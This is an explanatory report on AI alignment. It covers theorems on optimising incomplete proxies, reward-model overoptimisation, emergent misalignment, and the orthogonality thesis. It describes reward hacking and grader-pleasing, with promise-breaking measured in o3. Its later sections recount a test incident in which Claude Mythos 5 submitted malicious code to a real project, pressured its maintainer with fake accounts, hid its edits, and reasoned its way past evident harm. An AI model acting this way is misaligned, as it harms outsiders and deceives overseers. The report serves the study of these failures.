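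The system receives a proxy in place of U. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them, and the system changes the world step by step to raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the other attributes unmentioned. Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose an attribute that the proxy omits were still above its lower bound in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The system could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its maximum, so the state was not final.

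The proof does not assume that the system is hostile to the unmentioned attributes, or even that it represents them. But the theorem alone does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state may not even be worse than the alternatives.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The best possible feed has 5 units of each attribute and a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the system instead ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. A feed that starts with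 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being has a utility of 18, so the optimisation leaves its users and owners worse off in total. A feed that starts with 3 units of everything has a utility of 12, so the same optimisation improves it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, which means roughly that it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Under this condition, optimisation will reduce people's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

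Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect that optimizing a proxy will eventually do more harm than good. A person's first hours on an app may be worth what they displace, but each further hour brings less benefit and displaces something more important. Each hour still raises the proxy, so the system keeps encouraging use long after the extra hours stop being worthwhile.

### Two attributes and a budget

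Neth tests this condition on a smaller example, in which people value happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each additional unit of an attribute therefore uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of about 6.64.

Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19 and x ≈ 4.25. If the world starts at (3, 3), maximizing the proxy lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25. The table shows one path the world could take.

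| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, x can rise without y falling because the starting state leaves part of the budget unused. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before. Giving up the last unit adds only 0.08.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the same optimisation raises its value from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition still holds, so Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain when optimising a proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and here y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −10, x would gain less than another 0.1 and the total value would be about −5.7.

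Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The set of feasible states above a very low level of utility now extends to infinity, so the condition fails. Yet maximizing x still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state.

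He proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum, so a system that maximizes the proxy cannot reach the best state. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, so maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were.

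Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It doesn't hold from (2, 2), which is worth only 4. By Neth's measures, maximizing x gives about 2.4 less value than the best state from either start. It gives 1.75 less than doing nothing from (3, 3), but 0.25 more from (2, 2).

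Actual Balance identifies the harmful cases correctly, but it does so by assuming that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing the unmentioned attribute. The theorem adds only that the system will sacrifice that attribute. Neth finds the assumption plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for an objective that omits health or friendship, but it is less obvious when the objective omits something minor or when things are already very bad in the place concerned.

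The theorems also describe only where the process ends, not how long it takes. People who stop a system early may keep the gains and avoid the losses, but only if they notice that things are getting worse. And the model assumes that one fixed function can describe what people value, which is disputed.

### Objectives that count everything and still go wrong

Adding the missing attributes to the objective does not always solve the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, with an objective that rises with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. The agent can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the agent's best option may be to serve as many as possible, even though nobody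 enjoys them. The agent could not then improve satisfaction without serving fewer meals, but the owner wanted a different compromise between the two.

An objective can also be right about almost every state and wrong about one. In another example, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. Cross and colleagues compare what people want with a proxy that an agent might have learned:

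| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, but an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. Suppose developers test an agent's values and accept the agent if those values disagree with people's in only a small share of states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one error can accept a proxy that leads to the worst state. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error about one of them could be enough to lead the agent to the worst one.

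They prove a stronger result for continuous worlds, in which states shade into one another. A catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates some error, however strict the test is. They construct the proxy by taking the true values and adding a spike at the worst possible state, so narrow that the test almost never samples it.

These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training finds them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy, which their model does not include.

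*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an error that training could more plausibly produce. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook her more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

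Reward models are prone to this mistake because people judge behaviour partly by what they expect it to lead to. The standard training method assumes that people judge only what happens in the example they are shown. The resulting model can therefore give a high score to a promising situation even if nothing good has happened yet.

A three-state model shows how much damage this can do. An agent in the common state gets a reward of 0. To reach its goal, worth 20, it has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave has a 1 in 15 chance of success. If it always heads for the goal, it averages a reward of about 1.1 per time step.

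Now suppose the reward model gives the intermediate step a score of 2, because people who see the agent there expect it to succeed. Under this model, going round the whole circuit earns about 1.3 per time step, while staying at the intermediate step earns 2, so the agent stays there for good. Its true reward is −1 at every time step, the lowest average possible, even though the reward model is right about the other two states.

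According to Marklund and colleagues, this can happen when an agent cannot return to the goal often but can stay at or keep repeating a promising intermediate step. They find both features in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which the game ended and the agent could earn nothing more. With a learned reward model, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

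They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward the one-minute exercise for its own sake. Since a cured patient leaves, the AI therapist could get the most reward by repeating that exercise forever. A well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but it might then have to keep finding similar errors.

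### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media feeds are the most familiar real-world test of the argument, because companies have optimised them for engagement for years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite them as perhaps the clearest example of harm from a misaligned objective. If they are right, engagement should rise while something that users value falls.

The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues only partly supports this. Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the proxy went up. The audit's 806 participants rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed, so by their own account they got less of what they wanted from political content. But they rated the ranking's tweets as a whole slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations.

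People's ratings of single posts are also an imperfect measure of what they value. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by these ratings, hostility towards the reader's own political side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what users ask for can therefore also leave out values, such as fairness to people the users disagree with.

A small study suggests what some users would choose instead. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. Asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, the participants favoured accuracy and diversity, and they judged their feeds more satisfying than one designed for engagement. But people may rate a feed more highly because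 they made it themselves. The study also excluded anyone whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so it cannot show how common this mismatch is.

The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement with the site by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on their party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or well-being.

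Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political opinions, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they still followed on the chronological feed. This may also help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes.

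The shift in opinion on X is a side effect that an engagement score does not measure. Whether it counts as a loss depends on one's politics, so it is weak evidence that people end up worse off. The well-being result is more relevant and goes against the simple version of the argument, though seven weeks may be too short for an effect to appear. This kind of experiment also misses changes that affect both groups, such as users writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger.

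Protecting some values seems to require little sacrifice. *Bonsai* (2025) cites research in which moving antidemocratic posts further down the feed reduced hostility between parties without making the experience worse for users. This would be surprising if the feed had already been as satisfying for users as it could be.

None of these studies found that the ranking had pushed something people value close to its minimum. The theorems assume a system that controls all the resources and pursues the same proxy indefinitely. A social media company controls only part of its users' time, and users can leave. Companies also revise their objectives, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to viewing time and then to predicted ratings. These limits may be protecting people as much as the feed's objective does.

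### How reward models fail under pressure

Researchers can optimise a proxy much harder in a laboratory than a company would optimise a feed. This is called overoptimisation when it makes the thing the proxy stands for worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model has three possible answers to a question. It gives a good one (0.9 on a scale of true acceptability) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the good answer above the mediocre one, but it scores the poor answer highest because it overvalues an irrelevant feature of that answer.

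A common way to optimise is to draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. These numbers give the following results.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the poor answer is among them | Average acceptability of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little optimisation against a reward model replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but much more optimisation finds the rare answer that the model scores wrongly. Checking a few ordinary answers would not reveal the error, because the score is a good guide to 98% of them.

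Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the language model's answers have the same probabilities as before training and grows as those probabilities change. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of this divergence, then fell, while the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising.

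More recent work has examined how far one can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in true reward for a simplified model:

improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. While K is small, more optimisation can bring more improvement. Once K passes the logarithm on the right, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

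Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger model in place of the human judge. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The largest improvement grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as predicted. This formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation. The growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. More human feedback therefore allows somewhat more optimisation, but developers cannot expect it alone to make a reward model safe under any amount of optimisation.

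These experiments are limited because the "true" reward comes from another model, the gold model, which may have its own blind spots. They show what happens when a weaker judge stands in for a stronger one. Aouad and colleagues say their law still needs testing with human preferences and with full training of the language model.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. Quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which gives every answer exactly 5 points too many is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks all the answers correctly. Errors matter when they favour the wrong answers.

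A value that the objective leaves out can also stay flat while the proxy reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model earned its proxy reward for surface features of legal writing, including citations and jargon. During training, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 as the model learned to sound more like a lawyer, but its reasoning did not improve and the true reward stayed close to zero.

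The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation across different training methods and model sizes. This partly fills a gap left by Cross and colleagues, who showed that harmful proxies exist but not how likely they are to be found. Optimisation does find the places where a reward model is wrong, even when they are rare. But in these experiments it led to bad answers, and the reward models' errors were nothing like a spike in reward at the worst possible state.

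### From bad answers to catastrophe

In a second paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign. Developers can usually correct the objective. The paper examines the conditions under which a much more capable agent would instead cause a catastrophe.

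Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that lead to them. They compare two extremes. A robot whose controls are set at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and almost nothing that people value would survive. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these extremes.

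Under their conditions, virtually any outcome-based proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. This result goes further than the theorems of Cross and colleagues, which show only that a bad proxy exists. It also fits the rise and fall in the reward model experiments, since an agent with the right, limited amount of capability produces valuable results. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as quantilizers.

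A sceptic can question the assumption that nearly every extreme outcome is terrible for people. The assumption is plausible for objectives chosen at random, but developers do not choose objectives at random, and how much a trained system learns about human values is an open question. A sceptic can also doubt that future systems will maximize a fixed score for outcomes. Training a system to imitate human actions, for example, scores the actions directly rather than by their outcomes, so the result does not apply to it. But imitation alone cannot teach a system to do what no human knows how to do, such as cure a disease that no doctor can cure, and such tasks are a large part of why people want to build more capable systems.

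## Knowing human values and acting on them

The theorems about incomplete objectives assume that a system has no reason to protect anything its objective omits. A recommender that learns only from clicks and viewing time fits this assumption well, because it has no other information about what its users value. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a large amount of human writing, in which people praise, blame, apologise and argue about right and wrong. Whether such a model lacks human values depends on whether "lacking" them means not knowing them or not acting on them.

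### Representing, judging and being moved

A system represents human values if it contains usable information about what people care about. It could predict, for example, that most people would mind a stranger reading their letters. It can judge by those values if it can apply them correctly to a particular case, which also requires getting the relevant facts right. It acts on those values if they change what it does when they conflict with something else, such as finishing a task.

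People can know human values without acting on them. A fraudster who targets lonely widowers understands loneliness very well and could probably tell a jury which of two frauds was crueller, but this does not stop him. An "amoralist", in philosophy, is a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong but feels no motivation to avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalists say it is not, and hold that the supposed amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong.

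For a machine, we can leave feelings aside and ask whether its behaviour depends on the value. Researchers can test this by changing the facts and watching what the machine does. If it drops a plan on learning that the plan would hurt someone, but carries on when the plan would hurt no one, then the harm affects its behaviour.

A questionnaire can test what a model knows about ethics, and hard cases can test its judgment, but neither shows how it will act many hours into a difficult task. The difference between knowing values and acting on them matters for manipulation because a system that knows what people fear but gives no weight to their interests is more dangerous than one that knows nothing about people.

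### How the worry changed

Ten years ago, many researchers worried mainly that AI systems would not know what people value. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls imagining a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a beautifully built house of cards there. In 2015 she seriously worried that the robot would not know that people wanted the house of cards left alone. By 2024, Google's Gemini could correctly answer what the robot should do with it.

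She now worries that a model will know what people would disapprove of, but "that's not the optimization target we give it". She gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose developers reward it when its code goes into use. Reviewers miss some subtle faults, so the reward model learns to favour code that gets into use over code that does what people want. Later the developers trust the assistant enough to give it wider permissions for an experiment. Planting a weakness that lets it release code without any review may then be the best action by its objective. The assistant could do this while knowing that nobody wants it.

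Dragan also argues that this knowledge encourages deception. A system that wrongly thought people wanted endless code would release the code openly, and people could correct the system, but one that knows they would object can succeed only by hiding what it does. However, a bad objective does little damage if the system can't pursue it coherently in situations unlike its training. She regards whether a system can do this as a major crux.

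The obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and train it towards that. Dragan finds this promising, but she gave an example of why it was not yet reliable. She asked a model whether it would do something that merely made people think they were happy, if really improving their lives were too costly. When she asked for a yes or no and an explanation, the model answered no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked only for a yes or no, it answered yes. The example is two years old and newer models may be more consistent, but it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still judge inconsistently.

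### The orthogonality thesis

A system can understand what people want without caring about it. The best-known version of this idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and still want only to make paperclips.

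The argument draws on David Hume's view that beliefs about the world do not move anyone to act without some desire. Learning that a plan would kill people changes an agent's mind only if it already cares about people, or about something their deaths would affect. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs would motivate any fully rational being, one could build a very capable planner that never forms those beliefs or is not motivated by them.

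He writes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Some moral realists object that there are moral facts, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and that anyone who really grasps them is moved to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. But all three claims are disputed, and the last is hard to reconcile with the fact that some clever people do terrible things. Bostrom can also reply that a being without this moral insight may still be extremely good at getting what it wants, and that this is enough to make it dangerous.

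In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis is used, arguing that the case for catastrophe relies on two meanings of intelligence. The claim that AI will surpass us concerns general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on our goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. If a future system has general intelligence, we cannot assume that it will keep making paperclips without ever asking whether they are worth making. This is a fair criticism of arguments that switch between the two meanings. It offers limited reassurance, though, because a system that reflects on its goals has to evaluate them by some standard, and that standard may be the goals it already has.

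I think the most important practical limitation of the thesis is that it is about which minds are possible, not which ones training produces.

Language models get their abilities and their aims from much the same data, so the two may be closely linked in the systems people actually build.

### The case for alignment by default

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that language models pick up basic human values early, well before they could plan an elaborate deception, because moral judgments appear throughout their training text and nearly everyone shares the basic ones. Supporters of this view can add that later training only has to bring out one of the many characters the model can already imitate, a helpful and honest assistant, rather than teach it ethics from nothing. Some developers also train models on written principles.

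Some evidence suggests that a model need not be malicious in general, even if nobody has trained it to be safe. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 7% of its answers showed malice towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Those answers came from a few narrow areas, including a terrible one, suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

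Tests of finished models point the same way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of research sabotage by four leading models. Such results are weaker evidence if the test could have missed a model that was hiding something. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, agrees with the main conclusions of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, but thinks the report often relies on weak evidence that its tests were reliable.

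The argument for alignment by default also has a gap, because a model has to represent villains as well as decent people to predict human writing. It learns enough to play an honest assistant, but it also learns enough to play other characters, and further training may bring those out instead.

### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after further training on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security. Without such a reason, the model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give people bad code.

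Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers using GPT-4o. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The table shows how far misalignment spread under different kinds of training.

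| Further training | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|
| Correct advice in one field | No broad misalignment |
| Wrong advice in one field | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real programming tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Text written by people | Broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned already |
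| About 200 harmless examples, after training on flawed code | The misalignment disappears |

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Some reasoning models trained with rewards for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

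Later work traces such characters back to the training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Misalignment also varies by question, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

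These results partly support both sides. A few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which suggests that good character is easy to reach. But it took only a few thousand bad examples to lose it, probably without erasing the model's knowledge of human values, such as that bank robbery is wrong. The most alarming results come from artificial data, and cheating on real programming tasks had narrower effects.

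### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning could weaken the link between a model's values and its behaviour by teaching it to do whatever it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy the grader and one trying to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

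Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did programming tasks in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The influence of the grader is the difference between them:

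influence = (share of promises broken if the grader rewards finishing) − (share broken if the grader rewards honesty)

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The difference was 16 percentage points for an early version (40% − 24%) and 78 points for a late one (87% − 9%). The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. So the late version could keep its promises, and nearly always did when it had learned that honesty scored well.

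A second set of tests used choices with no moral content, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 kinds of programming task, later versions of the model followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders more than early versions did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one each time. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat for reward raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

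The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these numbers do not apply to the product OpenAI released. Safety training may not solve the problem, though. A model that correctly guesses what the graders in its safety training reward will score well without caring about anything else, so the training will have nothing to correct. The method may also become harder to use, because some models recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test.

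### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The clearest case of a model acting against values it could state comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find protected data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

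In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This is manipulation by almost any definition, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The volunteer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no harm from the incident.

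The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it might simply have made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.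 They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay despite the information about harm to a stranger. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it complied in most replays but still attacked in 3 of 25.

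Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning suggests how the gap arises. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he was not. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi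 and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

Anthropic found the same bias when it investigated four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. In one of them, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic found no sign in any of these incidents that a model had goals beyond the exercise.

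### Newer models and awareness of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
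| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate is not always a sign of good values. GPT-5.5 never got as far as an attack, mostly because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have succeeded. This may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

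Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models respect outsiders more or are just better at noticing when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were made up. Its attacks may therefore be weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person, although they still broke the rules of the exercise.

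Measured improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, so better values may account for some of the progress.

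### Which systems lack values, and in what sense

A recommender that predicts clicks and viewing time lacks human values in every sense. It has some information about what people do, but its design gives it no way to judge whether a video is good for them or to act on that judgment.

Today's leading language models know about human values. Their judgment is good enough that Mythos 5 could usually recognise that its own attack was wrong when it was given the facts and asked directly. That judgment is less reliable when the wording changes or when an honest verdict would mean giving up on a task. The evidence also calls into question whether it controls what the models do. The failure to act on it is clearest in Mythos 5 during long, difficult cybersecurity exercises, and in versions of o3 that had no safety training. Several other models show the same failure to a lesser degree, but nobody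 has shown that it is common in ordinary conversations.

The models in these experiments were trying to finish an assigned task or earn a good score, and their concern for people was too weak to stop them. None of the experiments found a system with a strange final goal like making paperclips, Bostrom's example. These results are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only a claim about what is possible. They are also compatible with a modest version of alignment by default, in which models acquire decent habits from human writing and keep them until training or a hard task gives them enough reason to act otherwise.

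Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict how it will act. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then later reasoned its way into fixing prices while running a simulated business. A company that wants to know whether its sales agent would frighten customers into buying has to observe how the agent behaves when it tries to make a sale.

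## How training can produce manipulation nobody asked for

A sales agent might learn to frighten its customers because frightened customers bought more during training, even if nobody wanted this. The agent's objective counts sales and leaves out the customer's peace of mind, and the customer's state of mind helps decide whether there is a sale. The worry about narrow objectives and the worry about manipulation meet here. The argument that training alone will lead some systems to manipulate people depends on four claims:

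1. The system's score depends on how people respond to it.
2. In some cases, changing people raises the score more than serving them does.
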